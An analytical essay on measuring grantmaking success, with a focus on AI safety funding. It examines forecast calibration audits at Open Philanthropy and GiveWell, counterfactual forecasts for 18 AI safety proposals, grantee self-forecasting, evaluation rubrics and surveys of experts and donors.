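The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts, and lower is better. An officer who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%.

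That is a small improvement on 0.25 for people who had investigated the grants. To see where it comes from, split the score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration.

Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen. Here 51% of them did, so it is 0.51 × 0.49, or about 0.25. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates events that will happen from events that won't. Prieto put it at 0.037, out of a maximum of about 0.25. That leaves about 0.004 for miscalibration, so nearly all of the room for improvement was in resolution.

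A forecaster who says 50% every time can be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about the grants. Open Philanthropy's staff did only slightly better than that. Suppose an officer can only sort 100 events into a likely half, of which 70% happen, and an unlikely half, of which 30% happen. Her resolution is 0.04 and her Brier score is 0.21, close to the staff's actual figures. If the events are project milestones and she can fund only 50 projects, choosing the likely half gets her 35 successes, compared with 25 on average from choosing at random, but she misses the other 15 projects that would have succeeded.

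One explanation is that officers usually spent only seconds or minutes on a forecast. They can become well calibrated by learning the limits of their knowledge, but better resolution requires research into each grant. Untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, scored about 0.21, and users of the public forecasting site Metaculus averaged 0.150. Both groups could revise their forecasts and answered different questions from the officers, so their scores are only roughly comparable with the officers' scores. Prieto was unsure whether better scores would be worth the extra time.

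Forecasts over longer periods were about as accurate as short ones, but this doesn't show that staff can predict the distant future. They chose what to predict and may have avoided distant events that seemed too hard to predict. Only 13% of the predictions were for four or more years ahead. An officer who can predict whether a team will publish within five years may still be unable to predict whether the paper will matter in fifteen.

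### Officers who score their own predictions

The officer who made a prediction usually scored it too, because she was the one in touch with the grantee. Suppose she gave each of 100 events a 70% chance. Sixty clearly happened, 25 clearly didn't, and 15 are debatable, perhaps because the team hired someone part-time or finished a month late. The share that came true is between 60% and 75%, depending on how she scores the debatable events. She could reach perfect calibration by counting ten of them as successes, without being dishonest.

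Officers typically scored predictions about grants up for renewal while investigating the renewal. An officer who has come to like a team has a reason to interpret its results generously. She may also help decide whether a prediction comes true, such as the prediction, given an 80% chance, that Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant. Because staff left predictions about active grants until renewal, 487 of the 1,345 that had come due had not been scored. Nobody knows whether these would have made the results look better or worse. A funder could check for bias with little effort by having a second person score a random 100 predictions without seeing the probabilities.

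Open Philanthropy's page on its internal forecasts lists no review after 2022. The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, wrote in 2026 that its grantmakers still often make predictions about grants, although it closed its fund for forecasting projects that March. A second review would be much more informative than the first. Few of the original predictions looked more than four years ahead, so at least 1,000 of those not yet due in 2022 should have come due by now. Together with the overdue predictions, they would roughly triple the sample.

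GiveWell, which recommends grants mainly in global health, has published a similar check of its own forecasts. *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 660 forecasts that GiveWell's researchers made from 2021 to 2023, of which 198 had a result. The researchers slightly overestimated the chance of events they thought likely and slightly underestimated the chance of the rest. For example, events with an average forecast of 17% happened 25% of the time. Open Philanthropy's forecasts show the same pattern, and both funders could improve their scores a little by moving their forecasts towards 50%.

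GiveWell also found that its researchers and grantees were often too optimistic about timing. In January 2022 it gave a 60% chance that, by April 2023, it would estimate the benefit of a water treatment programme to be at least six to eight times that of giving people cash. By April it didn't have enough new data to update the estimate, so it couldn't score the forecast. Delays like this matter for staged grants, where a late result can end a project. Suppose a team has a 60% chance of reaching a milestone within 12 months and an 80% chance within 18. A funder that drops teams that haven't reached it by month 12 will lose a quarter of those that would have reached it by month 18 (20 out of 80).

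### Eighteen proposals with and without a donation

Grant officers normally predict what will happen if they make a grant, but to know what the grant adds, they also need to predict what will happen if they don't. In August 2026, FutureSearch published both kinds of forecast for 18 AI safety proposals then seeking funding, as a case study for a product it sells. Its software estimated the chance that each project's work would lead a named outsider to take a costly public action by the end of 2028. It made 54 forecasts for $57, covering each project with no donation, a partial donation and the full amount.

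Each proposal had its own version of the outcome. The table gives five of them, and the last column follows from the others.

| Project and outcome | Amount sought | Chance with no donation | Chance with full amount | Points gained per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarbell Center: two official proceedings cite journalism it supported | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | 1.8 |
| Timaeus: two outside safety groups use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | 0.5 |
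| ControlAI: 250 members of parliament back its campaign | $1 million | 39% | 70% | 3.1 |
| Transluce: two AI companies or government institutes document use of its tools | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% | 0.5 |
| AI Safety Camp: safety groups adopt two of its outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 20 |

A donor who wanted to fund the organization most likely to succeed would choose the Tarbell Center, which trains and supports journalists. But its success is likely even without the donation, which adds only three percentage points. Transluce, the nonprofit behind Docent, is much less likely to succeed, but the full donation raises its chance from 21% to 31%. The 21% forecast allows for the possibility that other funders contribute. If Transluce received the full amount and succeeded, the chance that it would have succeeded without this donor would be about two-thirds (21/31).

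The forecasts can also help a donor decide when to stop giving. The first $500,000 for Transluce raises its chance from 21% to 25%, or 0.8 points per $100,000. The remaining $1.46 million raises it to 31%, or about 0.4 points per $100,000. AI Safety Camp gains far more per dollar, but two safety groups' use of its work probably isn't worth the same to a donor as two labs' use of Transluce's tools, and FutureSearch warns against reading its ranking as an order of merit. The camp's figure is also high mostly because it asked for so little. Forecasting software that gave every project about ten points, whatever the size of the grant, would produce a similar figure.

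The effect of a donation to Transluce is also unclear. Transluce reports many more users of Docent than company documents show, and FutureSearch expects a donation to help mainly by letting Transluce promote disclosure standards, which would lead companies to publicly document their private use of its tools. Some of the ten points would then come from companies reporting what they already do. Better disclosure may be worth funding, but a donation would add fewer new users than the forecast suggests.

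Nobody can score these forecasts until the end of 2028, and even then the gains from donations will be hard to check, because each project either gets the money or doesn't. The 18 forecasts add up to 5.9 expected successes if the donor funds none of the projects and 8.5 if it funds them all, for about $15.8 million. About 70% of the successes expected with full funding would therefore have happened without the donor's money. Even if the projects are independent, luck would typically move the total by about two up or down, so the count in 2028 will be weak evidence of whether the donations made much difference.

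For three of the projects, FutureSearch compared its forecasts with those of an ordinary Claude Code agent. The agent gave Transluce a 25% chance without a donation, close to the 21% in the table. It gave ControlAI 55% instead of 39%, after taking the campaign's own count of supporters at face value. It gave GPAI Policy Lab, which works on ways to prove how an AI model was trained, 28% instead of 11%, partly because it found favourable evidence that FutureSearch's software had missed. These gaps of 16 and 17 points are larger than the typical 13-point gain from a full donation. Errors in the starting level may partly cancel out when a donor subtracts one forecast from another, but no one has tested that here. FutureSearch says its software has beaten other agents on thousands of other questions, which is some reason to trust the levels of its forecasts but less reason to trust the differences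 between them.

Such forecasting software costs about a dollar per forecast, so a funder can afford to use it as a second opinion. When comparing forecasts, a funder can check which facts each forecaster looked up. For ControlAI, only one of the two forecasters had checked how many members of parliament the campaign listed by name.

### Asking grantees for probabilities

In August 2026, the donor adviser Jack Lewars proposed that grantees forecast their own results. The donor and grantee would agree in writing on a handful of indicators before the donor gives any money, and the grantee would assign a probability to each. Once a year, they would score all of them, including the failures. This would prevent the common trick of listing many possible outcomes and later reporting only the one or two that happened. Lewars sells this kind of advice, but the plan is simple enough for donors to try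 without hiring him.

His main example is a plan that his firm agreed with an American climate advocacy group in 2025. These are most of its targets.

| Target | Chance of success, according to the group |
|---|---|
| Protect loan subsidies at the Department of Energy | 25% |
| Keep tax credits for advanced geothermal and nuclear power until at least 2029 | 60% |
| Pass the PROVE IT Act, on emissions intensity | House 20%, Senate 30% |
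| Pass a revised carbon border charge | House 20%, Senate 25% |
| Pass an energy act with meaningful regulatory reform in 2027 | House 15%, Senate 30% |
| Pass a bipartisan bill on permits in the 119th Congress | 65% |

The group promised outcomes, most of which a donor can check in the public record, rather than, say, 50 meetings with lawmakers, which it could have arranged whether or not anyone listened.

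The group gives the PROVE IT Act a 20% chance of passing one chamber and a 30% chance of passing the other. The bill must pass both to become law, and if the votes were independent, the chance of that would be 6%. Support in one chamber usually helps in the other, so the true figure is probably higher, but by the group's own estimates it can't exceed 20%. A donor who scored the two chambers separately could record a success for a bill that never became law. If the permits bill fails, the group gives a 75% chance to "groundwork laid" for the next Congress, provided that Democrats control the House. The group would have to decide for itself what counts as groundwork, and nobody would score the target if Democrats lost the House.

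Lewars claims that asking programme teams how likely they are to reach each milestone exposes both overclaiming and easy targets. Fundraisers like to show donors impressive milestones, and he finds that a percentage from the team quickly reveals how likely each one is. If a team gives itself a 95% chance on everything, he asks whether the targets are worth reaching. Both checks work in the first conversation, before there are any results to score, because the people who have to do the work are giving an honest estimate, perhaps for the first time.

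The yearly scoring is a much weaker check. Suppose a grantee states a 65% chance for each of five targets that really have a 40% chance. A donor who becomes suspicious when two or fewer succeed will wrongly suspect about 24% of honest grantees and miss about 32% of those that exaggerate. After five years and 25 targets, becoming suspicious at 13 or fewer successes reduces these errors to about 13% and 8%, but the donor will have renewed the grant several times by then. These error rates also assume that the targets are independent, but the outcomes of six bills before the same Congress are related.

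Grantees can also adapt to the check on easy targets. Once a team learns that the donor questions 95% forecasts, it can state 65% for three things it is almost certain to do, then report that it achieved all of them. An honest team with three independent 65% chances would also achieve all three 27% of the time, so the donor can't tell the two teams apart. An outside forecast made at the start would help, because it would reveal that the team's 65% was suspiciously low. The donor should also ask the team for the chance of success without the grant. A permits bill with a 65% chance of passing may have had a 63% chance without this group, and the climate plan wouldn't show this.

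Lewars wants donors to reward calibration and ambition over a high success rate, and says it is fine to keep funding a project that missed every target. Grantees will believe this only after seeing donors do it. Until then, a team that depends on one donor has good reason to choose safe targets, much as researchers do in Manso's model. Lewars also treats a refusal to agree on clear indicators as a serious warning sign. That seems fair for an advocacy group with a bill in Congress, but too harsh for a theory group that can't name a result it expects within the year.

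Lewars estimated that the work would take the grantee about half a day. Someone with experience inside an organisation replied that monitoring usually takes longer than that for even one funder, and becomes extremely time-consuming when several funders each negotiate their own indicators. Lewars answered that reporting on the climate plan would take less than ten minutes, since each bill either passed or didn't, though he admitted that grantees usually want to add explanations. He agreed that funders should share indicators, and thought they should choose them together because a grantee is in a weak position to ask.

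Ten minutes is believable for bills, because Congress records the votes. The interpretability group would need longer to show whether its detector works on new models, though it would presumably run that test anyway. Shared indicators would save more time than short forms, but they carry a risk that Lewars doesn't discuss. If five funders use the same list, a team that exploits a flaw in it gains an advantage with all five instead of just one, so the reward for exploiting it is five times as large.

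### Why fund managers don't write indicators down

Some fund managers have tried forecasting and found it too slow. When donors asked, the Long-Term Future Fund's managers said they had no formal process for it. One of them, Oliver Habryka, said that getting five people who readily disagree to agree on precise wording took too long for many grants. When he made forecasts for his work on LessWrong, he usually needed 5 to 10 hours to produce a set that felt useful for judging its performance.

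At that rate, the fund's 263 grants in the year to March 2023 would have required between 1,300 and 2,600 hours, or roughly a full-time job, and most of its managers worked part-time. Ten hours is a much smaller burden relative to a $2 million grant than to the fund's average grant over the years, which was about $43,000. A colleague of Habryka's thought that forecasts might make sense for the larger grants. The person who raised the question also doubted that managers need to agree on one wording, since each could write down a prediction and ignore the others'.

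A manager at a sister fund, which pays for projects that support the effective altruism movement, gave a more personal reason. He found it "hard and scary" to turn his hopes into something measurable, and felt vaguely guilty about not trying harder. He expected to spend more time looking for reasonable proxies than thinking about whether the grant was good, and preferred to recognise success when he saw it. His preference has some merit, because the early signs that matter most may be ones nobody thought to list, and an officer who has followed a project closely can notice them. But an officer without a written prediction can easily persuade herself that she had hoped for whatever happened.

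Managers also described methods that take less effort. They already scored each application from −5 to +5, so they could follow up on grants that one manager loved and others disliked to learn whether the fund should require broad agreement or back individual enthusiasm. Another suggestion was to forecast whether the manager would still be very excited about the grant after one, two or ten years, or better, whether a trusted outsider would rate it at least 7 out of 10. Answering such a question takes a minute. The outsider's rating is still an opinion, like a mentor's rating of a fellow, but the outsider has no past decision to defend.

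### A critic's case for written criteria

Jason Green-Lowe thinks the funders' informality does deeper harm. He ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that stopped operating in 2025 after the main AI safety funders turned it down. In a long criticism that June, he argued that funders in other fields can improve by trial and error. A malaria funder sees how malaria rates change where its grantees work, and learns which grants did best and, over time, which ways of choosing grants are good. AI governance funders can't learn this way, however careful they are, because success or failure in their field is distant and all-or-nothing, and a catastrophe would come too late for them to correct anything.

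He recommends rubrics, published lists of criteria with points for each. Before working on AI, he ran funding rounds for homelessness services, where a rehousing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised and up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance. Grantees could estimate in advance whether they were likely to be renewed. Funders could still overrule the total, but they would have to explain why. The rejection letters he received contained no scores or benchmarks, so he couldn't tell what results would have been good enough.

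A funder told Green-Lowe that awarding points for meetings with Congress would lead to hundreds of worthless meetings. Green-Lowe replied that the funder could also award points for the quality of the meetings. He compared a good rubric to a food inspector's checklist, where restaurants know what is on the list and the easiest way to pass is to have a clean kitchen.

The comparison also shows that his case is weakest on how to score the indicators. A checklist works for kitchens because people already know that clean ones make fewer customers ill, and apartments are very close to what a homelessness programme exists to provide. If AI governance funders can't learn which grants succeed, as he argues, they also can't learn how many points a meeting or an amended bill deserves. A rubric would make their guesses consistent, but they might be wrong. It would still have some value because critics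 could see and dispute the weights, and a group like his could decide not to apply.

He also overstates how little funders can learn. They will never observe a rate of AI catastrophe, but they can check whether a bill used a grantee's wording, and the 2022 audit shows that they can compare hundreds of predictions with results. One reason Open Philanthropy's staff gave for forecasting was that impact is often difficult to measure, so they can at least be held accountable for their accuracy on nearer events. This feedback makes an officer better at predicting uptake but doesn't show whether uptake reduces the risk.

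A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund once suggested measuring projects in a common unit, the "micro-doom", a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. A project that lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points averts 100 of them. By 2025 he had concluded that estimating this correctly was very difficult and that funders mostly had to rely on qualitative judgement. Green-Lowe thinks that even a guess to the nearest factor of ten would be better than none. Such a guess could help a funder rule out poor projects, but if two guesses are each uncertain by a factor of 100, a tenfold difference between them is very weak evidence that one project is better.

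### Surveys of experts and donors

If results can't show which early goals are worth pursuing, a funder can ask experts. Partly because it had so much trouble naming good intermediate goals for AI governance, Open Philanthropy commissioned a survey from the think tank Rethink Priorities. In October and November 2022, researchers contacted 229 people they had reason to think knowledgeable and received 107 replies (47%). The resulting report, *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (2023), defines an intermediate goal as more specific than reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe but less specific than a particular project. A comparable goal in global health would be improving literacy in sub-Saharan Africa.

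Rethink Priorities left the experts' ratings of the goals out of its public post and put them in a shared folder, with a policy on how readers could pass them on. At first people had to request access, and it approved every request. It later let anyone with the link read the folder, but kept the policy. There can be good reasons for discretion about political goals, but outsiders can't easily discuss in public which goals the experts favoured or where they disagreed. A grantee who has never heard of the folder may also not know what well-connected rivals know about funders' priorities.

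Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues openly published the results of a second survey in *New Survey*. They asked 51 experts from leading AI companies, universities and civil society what the companies should do. The experts overwhelmingly supported many practices, including risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, third-party audits, limits on how people may use a model, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

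A funder could reasonably conclude from the survey that a company accepting an outside audit is a better indicator than a citation. But the experts may all be wrong in the same way, since many of them know each other and read the same work. They also endorsed practices only in general, and a company can carry out an audit so narrow that none of them would have recommended it. A funder that counts audits would still record it as a success. The survey is therefore most useful for choosing which kinds of uptake to look for, and a funder must still judge each case.

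In 2026 Future Matters, a think tank in Berlin, reported that 13 of 22 major donors who earn money in order to give it away couldn't tell whether AI governance work achieves anything. Six of the 22 worked at leading AI companies, and four of those six couldn't tell, although they were better placed than almost anyone to see whether their employers responded to such work. Even if the 22 were a random sample, the group is so small that the share among similar donors could be anywhere from about 39% to 77%.

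The work may be succeeding even though donors are uncertain about it. Future Matters attributes their uncertainty to the difficulty advocacy groups have in showing what they have done, partly because a group that publicly claims credit for a law can damage its relations with the officials who passed it. Lewars holds donors responsible because they could ask for evidence and mostly don't. He is right that a group can tell a donor in private what it can't publish, and that a donor can call congressional staff to ask how much influence the group had. But the staff may be polite rather than candid, and some of the group's best work may have been with officials who would never confirm it.
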